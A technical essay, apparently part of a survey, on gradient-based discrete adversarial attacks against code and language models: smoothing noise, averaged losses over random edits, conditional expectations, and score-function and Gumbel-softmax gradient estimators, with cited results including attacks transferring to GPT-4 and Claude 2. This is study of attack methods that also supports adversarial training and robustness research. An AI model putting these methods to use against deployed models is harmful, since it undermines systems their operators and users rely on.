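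The comparison of single weights exaggerates the gap, though, because thousands of tiny changes can add up when the network mixes the embeddings. If the embeddings are $e_1, \dots, e_V$ and the noise covers one site, the mean squared shift in the embedding at that site is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Bigl\|\mu \sum_{j=1}^{V} \tau_j e_j\Bigr\|^2 = \frac{\mu^2}{V+2}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\|e_j\|^2,$$

because each coordinate of τ has variance 1/(*V* + 2) and the coordinates are uncorrelated. For a large vocabulary, this is μ² times the average squared length of an embedding. The typical shift is thus 1 per cent of an embedding's length, whatever the size of the vocabulary. Two unrelated embeddings of equal length lie about 1.4 lengths apart, so the shift covers roughly 1/140 of the distance to another token.

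The shift may be smaller than that estimate. The formula suggests that a single noise vector covers every position in the program, in which case each position gets only part of the noise. With 100 positions, the shift at each would fall to 0.1 per cent of an embedding's length. A site variable below 1 would reduce it further.

Noise of this size can remove only very fine detail. Under the generous estimate, the formula for waves in the previous section implies that it would halve the height of ripples so short that about 26 fit between two typical tokens. It would leave a barrier halfway between two names almost unchanged.

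The theory for convex losses would suggest far more noise than 0.01. For 10,000 variables and a search region about 1.4 across, the schedule of Duchi and colleagues starts with a radius of about 14 and still has a radius of 2.4 after ten iterations. Attack losses are not convex, so their theorem can't show that 0.01 was a wrong choice or explain why it worked.

Srikant and colleagues offer as evidence a plot of one program's loss surface, which looks flatter and smoother after smoothing. The plot shifts every coordinate by up to 0.05 along each of two directions. If the coordinates are the 10,000 weights at one site, the plot extends 5 each way, which is 500 times the noise radius. Smoothing would visibly change the surface at that scale only if the loss were extremely jagged. Otherwise, the two surfaces must differ for some other reason.

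### Other explanations for the gain

One candidate is the step size. The paper's formula for the sampled loss adds up the ten noisy losses without dividing by ten. If the code does the same, with an unchanged learning rate and no rescaling of the gradient, the smoothed attack takes steps about ten times as long, which could matter a great deal in a search of three iterations. The missing division may equally be just an error in the written formula.

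Another possibility is randomness inside the model. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, makes the loss vary from one evaluation to the next if it stays on during an attack. Averaging ten evaluations would reduce this variation even with no noise on the input. The paper doesn't mention dropout, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

Srikant and colleagues don't report a run with ten evaluations per step and μ = 0, which would test both explanations, and they don't vary μ. Their results show that the smoothing procedure as a whole helped, but not that the benefit came from averaging over a neighbourhood or that 0.01 was a good radius.

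The comparison also gives the smoothed attack more computation, because both attacks run for the same number of iterations but the smoothed one evaluates more gradients in each. If each update uses one gradient, three alternating iterations need six gradients without smoothing and 33 with ten samples for every update of *u*. The joint method needs 10 without smoothing and 100 with it.

Extra gradients alone are not enough, since the joint method used ten times as many on Python with one site and hardly improved. Running the unsmoothed attacks for longer wouldn't have closed the gap either, because with five sites both had levelled off. But an attacker who can compute 33 gradients could instead restart the alternating method from five different points, or draw many programs from the final probabilities and keep the best. Without a comparison against such alternatives, the 7-point gain is an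 upper estimate of what noise adds for the same amount of computation.

### Smoothed attacks as training data

Adversarial training uses an attack to make a model more robust. During training, the attack edits each batch of programs, and the model learns to predict the right names anyway. Srikant and colleagues trained the Python model in this way with the earlier attack and with their smoothed alternating attack, then measured success rates with one site:

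| Attack used in training | Earlier attack | Alternating | Alternating, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.87 | 23.16 | 30.25 |
| Earlier attack | 17.99 | 18.87 | 19.11 |
| Alternating, smoothed | 12.73 | 13.01 | 13.75 |

Training on the smoothed attack produced the most robust model against all three attacks. It is unclear how much of this robustness is due to smoothing, because no model was trained on the alternating attack without noise.

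Smoothing adds 7.09 points against the ordinary model but only 0.24 and 0.74 points against the two adversarially trained ones, a difference the paper doesn't discuss. Adversarial training may already have made the loss less jagged, leaving little for the noise to smooth out. It may also have removed the errors that only the smoothed attack could find. The large gains in the main experiment were against undefended models.

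### Later research on code models

Researchers have reused the 2021 formulation more readily than its smoothing noise. In *CLAWSAT*, Jia, Srikant and colleagues (2022) trained code models to represent a program and an adversarially edited copy of it similarly. They still measured an attack's strength by the number of sites, but they chose the sites at random and found the new names with the first-order method of Ramakrishnan and colleagues. They did not mention smoothing.

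Against this attack, their model's F1 score on Python summarisation was 40.70 with one site and 38.10 with five, while the score of the rival ContraCode fell from 28.97 to 25.14. A smoothed attack with optimised sites would probably have lowered both models' scores further. Going by the 2021 results, ContraCode's would have dropped more because it had no adversarial training. Jia and colleagues suggest that research on code may need stronger attacks.

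Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, did use the smoothing. They attacked the small seq2seq model on 1,000 Python programs with a limit of five sites, then gave the edited programs to large language models. Each model had to choose the function's name from a list of 500. The attack caused the seq2seq model to make errors on 44.76 per cent of the programs. Among the programs that each large model had named correctly before the edits, the attack caused errors on 29.49 per cent for GPT-3.5, 22.99 per cent for Claude 2 and 21.04 per cent for GPT-4.

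Edits optimised against a model with 48 million parameters thus transferred to far larger models. These figures don't show whether the noise helped, because Zhang and colleagues did not test transfer with programs from an unsmoothed attack. They also did not run a control with random edits, which would show how often a large model errs simply because the code is messier.

A prompt could also easily undo the transferred attack. Zhang and colleagues described the possible edits to GPT-4 and had it write an instruction to restore the original code before naming it. With this instruction, GPT-4 erred on 3.86 per cent of the edited programs. It erred on about 5 per cent of the unedited ones, so the attack no longer had a measurable effect.

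Two attacks on text-based models use most of the same methods as the 2021 attack. Hou and colleagues list convex relaxation, sampling and the joint choice of sites and tokens among the principles that text attacks had been missing, but they do not include noise. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) relaxes and projects the tokens in the same way. It also adds a second projection that limits how evenly the weights can spread over the vocabulary, which addresses the gap between fractional and real tokens more directly.

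*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a literature review, cites both the 2021 attack and CLAWSAT. Recent attacks on code, however, tend to search the discrete edits directly. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) trains a detector of machine-written code on edited programs. Its search has three objectives: fooling the detector, keeping the new names close in meaning to the old ones, and changing few characters.

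*Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) attacks models that find code to match a query. It uses a gradient to estimate how much each new name would raise a snippet's similarity to the query, then replaces names greedily. The estimate is linear and treats the replacements as independent. This reduces the computation needed for the search, but the estimate cannot account for names that raise the similarity only in combination, like the switches in the running example.

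*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) uses no gradients. A language model proposes dead code, then alternative control structures, then a new order of statements. The attack passes the best variant from each stage to the next, and finishes with greedy renaming if the target model's output is still correct.

When later code research uses randomized smoothing, it is often as a defence, and the noise consists of real edits. *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (2023) uses it to detect likely mispredictions. The paper argues that a Euclidean noise radius, which suits images, may not work for source code, so it renames identifiers at random and measures the noise by the number renamed. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) inserts, replaces or deletes characters in a random 90 per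 cent of a program's identifiers, and takes a vote over the model's predictions for the resulting programs.

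## Averaging the loss over random discrete choices

Srikant and colleagues' attack averages the loss over fractional programs, which nobody could run. An attacker can instead average the loss over real inputs by making each choice at random and adjusting the probabilities.

Suppose that an attack has *n* on-off choices, such as whether to flip each of *n* edges in a graph. Write *x* for a setting of these choices, with $x_i = 1$ if choice *i* is on, and *L*(*x*) for the attack loss of the resulting input. The attacker turns choice *i* on with probability $p_i$, independently of the other choices, so *x* follows a product distribution. The averaged loss is

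$$F(p) = \mathbb{E}[L(x)] = \sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^n} L(x) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{x_i}(1-p_i)^{1-x_i}.$$

The product is the probability of drawing the setting *x*. In the two-switch example, suppose switch A is on with probability 0.9 and switch B with probability 0.2. Both are on with probability 0.18, only A with 0.72, only B with 0.02, and neither with 0.08. The losses for these four settings are 0, 3, 3 and 2, in that order, so *F* = 2.38.

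The attacker now minimises *F* over the probabilities. *F* is a polynomial in them, so it has a gradient even if *L* is a step function. *F* is the multilinear extension of *L*, which *Smoothing Binary Optimization* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) defines by the same average.

If every $p_i$ is 0 or 1, only one setting can occur, and *F* equals the attack loss there. In between, *F* is linear in each probability separately. To see this, split the average according to choice *i*:

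$$F(p) = p_i\,F(p \mid x_i = 1) + (1-p_i)\,F(p \mid x_i = 0).$$

The two terms on the right contain the average losses with choice *i* fixed on and fixed off, while the other choices remain random. Neither average depends on $p_i$, so *F* is a straight line in $p_i$ with slope

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i} = F(p \mid x_i = 1) - F(p \mid x_i = 0).$$

The slope is the effect of turning on choice *i*, averaged over random settings of the others. Greedy search measures the same effect at a single setting of the others, so it misses changes that help only in combination.

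For a choice among several tokens, the attacker uses a list of probabilities that sum to one, and *F* is linear in each list. Computing the average exactly soon becomes impractical because, as *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) notes, *k* choices among *d* options require a sum over $d^k$ terms. With 20 sites and 51 options at each (50 replacements and the original), that is about 10³⁴ evaluations of the network, so attackers estimate *F* and its gradient from samples.

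### Why the best average is a discrete input

The lowest value of *F* over all probabilities is the lowest attack loss of any discrete input:

$$\min_{p \in [0,1]^n} F(p) = \min_{x \in \{0,1\}^n} L(x).$$

The proof is short. *F*(*p*) is a weighted average of the values *L*(*x*), so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. It equals that value when *p* puts all the probability on an input that minimizes *L*. *On Symmetric Pseudo-Boolean Functions* (2022) cites a 1972 source for the result.

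A fractional *p* can match this minimum only if every input it could produce is equally good. Learning the probabilities therefore adds no error at the global optimum. Continuous noise of fixed radius can add error by moving the minimum away from the best input. In *StochasticRank*, Ustimenko and Prokhorenkova (2020) found a similar bias when they smoothed the discrete losses that measure search-engine rankings.

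The absence of error depends on the attacker being able to turn the randomness off by setting each probability to 0 or 1. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) shows that the minimum of a multilinear function over a box lies at one of the box's corners. If the attacker must keep every probability between 0.1 and 0.9, the best corner for two switches is (0.9, 0.9), where the averaged loss is 0.56 instead of 0.

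### Fixing the choices one at a time

An attacker who ends the search with fractional probabilities can use the method of conditional expectations to convert them to a discrete input without raising the loss above *F*(*p*). Since *F*(*p*) is a weighted average of the expected losses with choice *i* on and off, at least one of the two is no higher than *F*(*p*). The attacker fixes choice *i* at the better value, then repeats this for the remaining choices one at a time.

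Suppose two switches, A and B, give a loss of 2 when both are off, 3 when only one is on, and 0 when both are on. If each is on independently with probability 1/2, the average loss is (2 + 3 + 3 + 0)/4 = 2. Fixing A on gives an average of (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, and fixing it off gives (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5, so the attacker turns A on. Turning B on then gives a loss of 0, while leaving it off gives 3. This procedure finds the joint attack, which greedy search from "all off" misses.

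The method also works for choices among several options. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Congruence Decomposition with Neural Block Solvers for Large-Scale PCI Assignment*, prove the guarantee for assigning identity numbers to the cells of a mobile network. Their loss is a sum over pairs of cells, so they can compute each average exactly and with little computation. A neural network's loss has no such formula, so with 20 sites and 51 options at each, the attacker would have to estimate 1,020 averages. At 100 samples each, this takes 102,000 evaluations, compared with at most 5,000 for the greedy search described earlier. The guarantee also no longer holds if an estimate is wrong enough to make the attacker pick a worse option.

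Drawing a few inputs at random takes less computation. If the loss is never negative, a low average *F*(*p*) also ensures that many draws have a low loss, because by Markov's inequality at most half of them can have a loss of 2*F*(*p*) or more. Karalias and Loukas (2020), in *Erdős Goes Neural*, use this argument to train a network that proposes solutions to graph problems. The argument also applies to the margin loss, where a value below κ means that the model makes an error. If the average is κ/10, at least nine draws in ten cause an error.

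### The k-switch example with learned probabilities

The loss of the *k*-switch example is $2 + \sum_i x_i - (k+2)\prod_i x_i$. The last term is zero unless every switch is on, in which case it cancels the 2 + *k* from the first two. Because the draws are independent, the average of the product is the product of the probabilities:

$$F(p) = 2 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i - (k+2)\prod_{i=1}^{k} p_i, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i} = 1 - (k+2)\prod_{j \neq i} p_j.$$

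For two switches, the slope in $p_1$ is $1 - 4p_2$. If B is on less than a quarter of the time, gradient descent turns A off, because A usually adds 1 to the loss. Once $p_2$ exceeds 1/4, the expected drop in loss from completing the attack outweighs that increase, and gradient descent raises $p_1$.

With more switches, the other switches are less likely to all be on together. If every probability is 1/2, the slope is $1 - (k+2)/2^{k-1}$. The table gives this slope and the value that equal probabilities must exceed for the gradient to favour the joint attack.

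| Number of switches | Slope when every probability is 1/2 | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.00 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.76 |

When the slope is negative, gradient descent raises the probabilities. If they all start at 1/2, it therefore moves toward the joint attack when there are two or three switches and toward "all off" when there are four or more.

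Fixing the choices one at a time fails at the same point. With four switches and probabilities of 1/2, the averaged loss is 3.625. Turning the first switch on raises it to 3.75, and turning it off lowers it to 3.5, so the procedure turns it off and ends at "all off" with a loss of 2. This satisfies the guarantee, since 2 is below 3.625, but the best loss is 0. *A Diffusion Model Framework for Unsupervised Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) proposes fixing several choices together. In this example, fixing two at a time still leads to "all off", and fixing three produces a tie between turning all three on and turning all three off. Fixing all four works, but it means trying every combination.

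The starting point matters just as much. With two switches and small steps, gradient descent reaches the joint attack whenever $p_1 + p_2$ starts above 1/2, as it does for seven eighths of possible starting points. If descent starts at the unmodified input, where both probabilities are 0 and both slopes are 1, it stays there.

Attacks on text usually start close to the original because the final text should resemble it. Guo and colleagues initially give each original token a score 12 or 15 above all the others. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the original token then has a probability of 84 or 99 per cent, respectively, and any particular replacement has a probability of at most about 1 in 190,000, so two replacements that help only as a pair would almost never occur together in the first samples.

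### Local minima and hardness remain

Averaging removes the gaps between permitted inputs, but it keeps the local minima. *Qubit-efficient quantum local search for combinatorial optimization* (2025) proves that the local minima of a multilinear function lie at discrete inputs. A discrete input is a local minimum exactly when its loss is lower than that of every input that differs in a single choice, though ties can also create flat stretches. A search that flips one choice at a time gets stuck at these same minima, so "all off" remains a trap for any number of switches. The averaged loss does let a search approach from the interior, where the gradient takes combinations of choices into account.

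The averaged loss has no isolated low points in the interior where the search could get stuck. According to *FourierSAT* (2019), wherever all the slopes of a non-constant multilinear function are zero, the function has a saddle, which falls in some directions and rises in others. For two switches, the saddle is at (1/4, 1/4), where the averaged loss is 2.25. The loss falls from there if both probabilities move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions.

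Liu and colleagues measured how much the shape of *F* matters on Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups to maximise the total weight of the edges between the groups. Their algorithm adds $y\sum_i (p_i^2 - p_i)$ to the averaged loss. This term is zero at every discrete input, so it leaves the real losses unchanged. A large positive *y* makes the function convex, and the algorithm then lowers *y* until the term pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1. On five graphs with 10,000 to 20,000 nodes, starting from the plain averaged loss (*y* = 0) gave cuts 8 to 18 per cent smaller than starting with *y* = 6.

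The plain averaged loss is therefore a poor place to start on those graphs. Attackers could try the same remedy, but they would have to guess a suitable *y* because they have no formula for the curvature of *F*. The remedy wouldn't help the four-switch attack, because with a large *y* the lowest point lies just below 1/2, and an optimiser that follows it as *y* falls ends at "all off".

No reformulation of this kind can make every problem easy, because finding the minimum of *F* means finding the best discrete input. For example, suppose the loss counts how many logical conditions an input fails. The condition "A is on or B is off" fails with probability $(1-p_A)\,p_B$, and adding up such terms for all the conditions gives the expected number of failures. The minimum is 0 exactly when some setting meets every condition, and deciding whether such a setting exists is NP-complete in general.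 Even reaching a local minimum can be slow. *On the complexity of local search in unconstrained quadratic binary optimization* constructs losses on which searches that flip up to a fixed number of choices at a time need exponentially many steps.

### The loss of an average input

Many attacks feed the probabilities to the network as if they were an input. This gives *L*(E[*x*]), the loss at the average input, instead of *F* = E[*L*(*x*)], the average of the losses. For text, the average input is a mixture of tokens like the one described earlier, and computing its loss takes only one evaluation of the network.

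The loss at the mixture can be lower than the loss of every real input. Suppose a site has two candidate names whose embeddings are the single numbers −1 and 1, and the network's loss is the square of the embedding. Both names have a loss of 1, so the averaged loss is 1 whatever their probabilities. An equal mixture has embedding 0 and loss 0. An optimiser that uses the mixture can therefore reach the minimum loss of 0, even though every name drawn from its solution has a loss of 1.

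The error can also go the other way. In the earlier single-switch example, the network's loss at fractional settings was 1 + 2*z* − 3*z*², which trapped the search at "off". A real switch is either 0 or 1, so *z*² = *z*, and replacing *z*² with *z* turns the formula into the averaged loss, 1 − *z*. Liu and colleagues prove that this substitution gives the averaged loss for any polynomial. The two losses agree everywhere only if the network's loss is linear in each choice separately.

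PRBCD, the graph attack compared with evolutionary search earlier, uses the mixture. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) introduced the attack and describes each variable as the probability of flipping an edge. But PRBCD evaluates the loss on a graph with fractional edges and draws a discrete graph only at the end, so the guarantee for *F* does not apply to the loss it optimises. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) adapts the attack to graphs that can have several edges between the same nodes, and this version also draws discrete graphs at the end.

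Guo and colleagues begin with the loss averaged over real texts, then replace it with an average over random mixtures that are close to single tokens. They warn that some sampled texts may fail to fool the model even after the optimiser has minimised this approximation. In their white-box tests, they sample up to 100 texts and stop at the first that succeeds.

### What independent choices leave out

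A product distribution cannot express "both or neither". If two switches are either both on or both off, with equal probability, the expected loss is (0 + 2)/2 = 1. If the switches are independent and each is on half the time, the expected loss is 2, because half the draws turn on only one switch.

The barrier arises because the switches are chosen independently. Suppose instead that the attacker turns all *k* switches on together with probability *q* and leaves them all off otherwise. The expected loss is then 2(1 − *q*), which falls steadily as *q* increases, however many switches there are. However, it is hard to know which choices to link. A distribution that allows every possible link among *n* switches has $2^n - 1$ free parameters, so learning it is as impractical as trying every input.

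Sampling each choice independently can also leave the search with a gradient of zero. Suppose that the loss is 0 when exactly one of two switches is on and 1 otherwise. When both probabilities are 1/2, turning on either switch helps and harms equally often, so both slopes are zero. The attacker has to favour one solution before the gradient helps. Max-Cut has this symmetry because swapping the two groups leaves the cut unchanged. Liu and colleagues push probabilities away from 1/2 when they stall near it.

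Using independent draws does not change the global optimum, because a single input is itself a product distribution, with every probability 0 or 1. It also does not assume that the words of a text are unrelated. Xu, He and colleagues (2022) note in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* that only the attacker's draws are independent, and that the network still evaluates each text as a whole.

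Xu and colleagues tested an attack with learned independent probabilities on a classifier that reads news articles character by character. They compared it with two searches that first shortlist the most influential positions. One then chooses replacements greedily, and the other tries every combination. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Characters changed, at most | Greedy | Every combination | Learned probabilities |
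|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.22 | 41.22 | 46.31 |
| 2 | 60.71 | 67.38 | 67.27 |
| 3 | 66.33 | 75.87 | 76.71 |
| 4 | 74.47 | 83.10 | 84.65 |
| 5 | 86.63 | over 10 hours | 90.21 |

Both searches use the same shortlist, so the gap of 7 to 10 points between them when two to four changes are allowed suggests that the replacements interact. Learned probabilities matched the exhaustive search in far less time. With four changes, they took 18 seconds on average, while the exhaustive search took more than five hours.

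The success rates don't prove that averaging found the interactions, though. The attack with learned probabilities also had a success rate 5 points higher when only one character could change, so there were no combinations to find. It can consider every position, while the other two methods are limited to the shortlist. It also had many attempts, since Xu and colleagues ran it with several settings, drew 100 texts for each setting and counted a success if any text worked within the budget.

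### What a budget does to the argument

The proof that a discrete input attains the lowest averaged loss assumes that the attacker may use any combination of choices. A limit of *B* changes excludes some combinations. Graph attacks commonly limit only the expected number of changes, $\sum_i p_i \le B$, where $p_i$ is the probability of making change $i$, so the averaged loss can be lower than the loss of every permitted input.

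Suppose there are two switches, the loss is 0 if both are on and 1 otherwise, and the budget allows at most one to be on. Every permitted input then has a loss of 1. But turning each switch on independently with probability 1/2 meets the budget in expectation and gives *F* = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The reduction comes entirely from draws that break the budget. The corner argument fails because moving probability from one switch to the other changes two variables at once, and *F* need not be linear along that path.

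Random draws often exceed the budget even when the expected number of changes equals it. With 20 sites, each changed with probability 1/4, and a budget of five, 38 per cent of draws make more than five changes. Geisler and colleagues accept only a final draw that meets the budget. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023), which builds on their attack, draws several graphs and keeps the best. Karalias and Loukas note that, when the constraint holds only in expectation, fixing choices one at a time can guarantee a low loss or a permitted solution, but not both.

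Their other approach restores the proof by adding a penalty β to the loss of every input that breaks the budget. If the attack loss is never negative and β exceeds its largest value, every forbidden input has a higher penalised loss than every permitted one, so the best permitted input minimises the penalised average. In the example above, β = 2 changes the average from $1 - p_1p_2$ to $1 + p_1p_2$, which is never below 1. Fixing choices one at a time is also guaranteed to end at a permitted input again if the penalised average starts below β.

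However, the penalty creates new local minima. Once an attack has used its full budget, replacing one change with a better one takes two flips. Undoing the old change first may raise the loss, and making the new one first incurs the penalty.

Xu and colleagues state the budget as a limit on the probability of making too many changes, but their algorithm penalises the negative logarithm of the probability that each feature stays the same, summed over features, which is easier to differentiate. Changing a feature with probability 1/2 adds 0.69 to the penalty, and changing it with probability 0.99 adds 4.6. Several uncertain changes can therefore incur a smaller penalty than one near-certain change, although a strict budget requires the attacker to commit to a few changes.

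*Geometric Algorithms for Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints* (2025) avoids forbidden inputs. Its algorithm converts a list of fractions into a distribution over a small number of permitted sets, and this number is roughly proportional to the number of variables. The best set's loss is no higher than the average loss, so the attacker can evaluate each set and keep the best one. However, the choices are no longer independent, and the average loss is no longer linear in each variable.

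## Estimating the gradient of the averaged loss

When there are more than a few choices, an attacker has to estimate the gradient of the averaged loss from random samples. The score-function estimator needs only the loss of each sampled input. Gumbel-softmax also uses the network's own gradients, which usually makes the estimates much less noisy. But it computes those gradients on mixtures of tokens, so it minimises a slightly different loss.

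### Weighting random inputs by their loss

Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of drawing the input *x*. The averaged loss is the sum of *L*(*x*)*P*(*x*) over all inputs. Changing a probability $p_i$ changes *P* but leaves every *L*(*x*) as it was. Since the derivative of *P* equals *P* times the derivative of log *P*,

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i} = \sum_x L(x)\,\frac{\partial P(x)}{\partial p_i} = \sum_x P(x)\,L(x)\,\frac{\partial \log P(x)}{\partial p_i} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[L(x)\,\frac{\partial \log P(x)}{\partial p_i}\Bigr].$$

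The gradient is again an average over random inputs, so the attacker can estimate it by drawing inputs from *P*, multiplying each loss by the derivative of log *P*, which statisticians call the score, and taking the mean. For an on-off choice, the score is $1/p_i$ if the choice is on and $-1/(1-p_i)$ if it is off. The formula for Gaussian noise given earlier is the same estimator with a Gaussian *P*. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) traces the method to several groups in the 1960s, one of which was working on nuclear reactors.

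The derivation never differentiates *L*, so the loss can be a step function or a number that a remote model returns. But if $p_i$ is 0, the sampling never picks choice *i*, so the estimate contains no information about how that choice affects the loss.

In the two-switch example with both probabilities at 1/2, the weight for switch A is 2 when A is on and −2 when it is off. All four draws are equally likely:

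| Switch A | Switch B | Loss | Estimate of A's slope | Estimate after subtracting 2 from the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| on | off | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| off | on | 3 | −6 | −2 |
| on | on | 0 | 0 | −4 |

The estimates in the fourth column average −1, which is the exact slope from the previous section. But no single draw gives −1, and one in four has the wrong sign. The squares of the estimates average 22, so the variance is 22 − 1 = 21.

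### Baselines

The last column of the table also averages −1, but its variance is 6 − 1 = 5. The number subtracted from the loss, called a baseline, doesn't change the expected estimate because the weights average to zero, with $p_i \cdot 1/p_i$ cancelling $(1-p_i)\cdot 1/(1-p_i)$. The baseline of 2 is the mean loss, and here no other constant gives a lower variance. If a switch is rarely on, the best constant is closer to the average loss with the switch on, because those rare draws have the largest weights.

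The attacker doesn't know the mean loss and has to estimate it. Using the mean of all the samples, including the one at hand, would make each baseline depend on its own sample and shrink the expected estimate. With two samples, it would halve it. The leave-one-out baseline avoids this by comparing each sample with the mean loss of the others:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Bigl(L(x_n) - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{m \neq n} L(x_m)\Bigr)\frac{\partial \log P(x_n)}{\partial p_i}.$$

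Petersen and colleagues found that this baseline works well at a jump. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows that the estimate is correct on average because the samples are independent. The book also gives a simpler equivalent formula, in which the attacker subtracts the mean of all *N* losses but divides the sum by *N* − 1.

In the two-switch example, an estimate from ten samples has a variance of 2.1 without a baseline, 0.50 with the true mean and 0.58 with the leave-one-out baseline. The leave-one-out baseline achieves most of the true mean's reduction in variance without extra loss evaluations. It can't help if all the samples have the same loss, because the estimate is then exactly zero. If the attacker sees only labels and one draw in 1,000 changes the label, ten samples give an estimate of zero 99 per cent of the time.

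The same estimator can also average over a model's outputs. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) uses it, with a leave-one-out baseline, to average a reward over the many responses a language model can give to the same prompt. This differs from the smoothing described here, which averages over inputs.

### Noise from the other choices

Suppose the attack has 18 more switches, each of which adds 1 to the loss when on. They don't affect A's slope, which is still −1 when every probability is 1/2, but they raise the mean loss from 2 to 11 and make it vary more. The variance of a single estimate of A's slope rises from 21 to 507 without a baseline, and from 5 to 23 with the best one. A baseline removes the part of the loss common to all samples, but not the random contributions of unrelated choices. More generally, Mohamed and colleagues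 point out that every extra term in the loss adds variance, even if it has no influence on the gradient.

One way to remove this noise is to draw an input and then flip each choice in turn, keeping the others fixed. Andriyash, Vahdat and Macready (2018) review this method in *Improved Gradient-Based Optimization Over Discrete Distributions*. It needs one loss evaluation for the original draw and one for each flip, which makes 21 in the example. The slopes of the 18 unrelated switches are then exact, and those of A and B have a variance of 4. With 21 samples and the best baseline, the score-function estimator gives every slope a variance of about 1.1. Flipping is therefore better overall but worse for the two switches that interact. For text with 20 sites and 50 replacements at each, flipping needs about as many evaluations as a round of greedy search.

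Better estimates can't help when the true gradient points the wrong way. Silva and White (2024), in *What to Do When Your Discrete Optimization Is the Size of a Neural Network?*, describe problems where good and bad solutions share so many choices that learning from the bad ones makes the good one less likely. They prove that in such a case, the method can find the best solution only if its loss falls exponentially with the number of choices. The *k*-switch example behaves this way. With ten switches and every probability at 1/2, the joint attack would need a loss below −500 instead of 0 before the gradient pointed towards it.

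### Gumbel-softmax

A white-box attacker can also compute how the network's loss responds to small changes in each embedding. To use this information, the attacker needs a differentiable calculation that connects the sampled token to the probabilities, such as Gumbel-softmax. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) and *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) proposed this method at the same time.

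Suppose that a site has three candidate names, *count*, *total* and *index*, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The attacker draws a number *U* between 0 and 1 for each name and converts it to Gumbel noise, −log(−log *U*). Adding this noise to the logarithms of the probabilities and picking the name with the largest sum selects each name with exactly its own probability. This is called the Gumbel-max trick. For one draw of the noise, the calculation looks like this:

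| | *count* | *total* | *index* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Logarithm of the probability | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 |
| Gumbel noise | 0.20 | 1.10 | −0.30 |
| Sum | −0.49 | −0.10 | −1.91 |
| Weight at temperature 1 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Weight at temperature 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

The winner is *total*. All the randomness now comes from the noise, whose distribution doesn't depend on the probabilities. With the noise held fixed, the winner depends only on the probabilities, but it changes abruptly when another name overtakes it. Gumbel-softmax replaces this abrupt choice with a softmax, which turns the sums into positive weights that add up to 1:

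$$w_j = \frac{\exp\bigl((\log \pi_j + g_j)/T\bigr)}{\sum_v \exp\bigl((\log \pi_v + g_v)/T\bigr)}.$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the probability of name *j*, $g_j$ is its noise, and *T* > 0 is the temperature. The weights approach a one-hot vector as *T* falls towards 0 and are nearly equal when *T* is high.

The attacker then mixes the three embeddings in these proportions and feeds the mixture to the network. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's gradients, works backward from the loss to the mixed embedding, then to the proportions, and finally to the logits. Logits are the real numbers that attacks usually adjust instead of the probabilities, and a softmax without noise converts them into probabilities. One backward pass gives a slope for every candidate at every site, whereas the score-function estimator gets only one number from each input.

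The difference is large in the example with 20 switches. With the probabilities at 1/2, the slope for a logit is a quarter of the slope for a probability, so the target for A's logit is −0.25. Even with the best baseline, the score-function estimator has a variance of 1.44. Suppose the network's loss at fractional settings *a* and *b* of the two interacting switches is 2 + *a* + *b* − 4*ab*, plus the sum of the other 18 settings. At temperature 1, Gumbel-softmax then has a variance of 0.05. The other 18 switches add nothing to this variance, because differentiating with respect to A removes their terms. But the Gumbel-softmax estimates average −0.17 instead of −0.25.

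*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) points out that the loss must be defined and differentiable between the discrete inputs. This requirement rules out models that return only a label and makes the method depend on what the network happens to compute for mixtures of those inputs.

### Lower temperature, less stable gradients

*The Concrete Distribution* explains that the gradients are correct on average for the relaxed loss but biased for the original one. This bias can reverse the direction of the search. In the earlier example of a single switch, the network loss is 1 + 2*z* − 3*z*² at a fractional setting *z*. The true averaged loss falls steadily as the probability *p* of turning the switch on rises. But at temperature 1, the average loss of the Gumbel-softmax mixtures rises until *p* reaches about 0.15 and only then falls, so a search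 that starts at a lower probability turns the switch off. At any temperature below 1/3, the expected gradient moves the search towards "on" from every starting probability.

Lowering the temperature makes the gradients less stable, which shows even with a network loss of 1 − *z*. If the switch starts with a probability of 1/2, the true slope for its logit is −0.25, and single Gumbel-softmax estimates behave as follows:

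| Temperature | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Mixtures between 0.01 and 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.167 | 0.07 | 98% |
| 0.1 | −0.248 | 0.6 | 23% |
| 0.01 | −0.250 | 2.0 | 2% |

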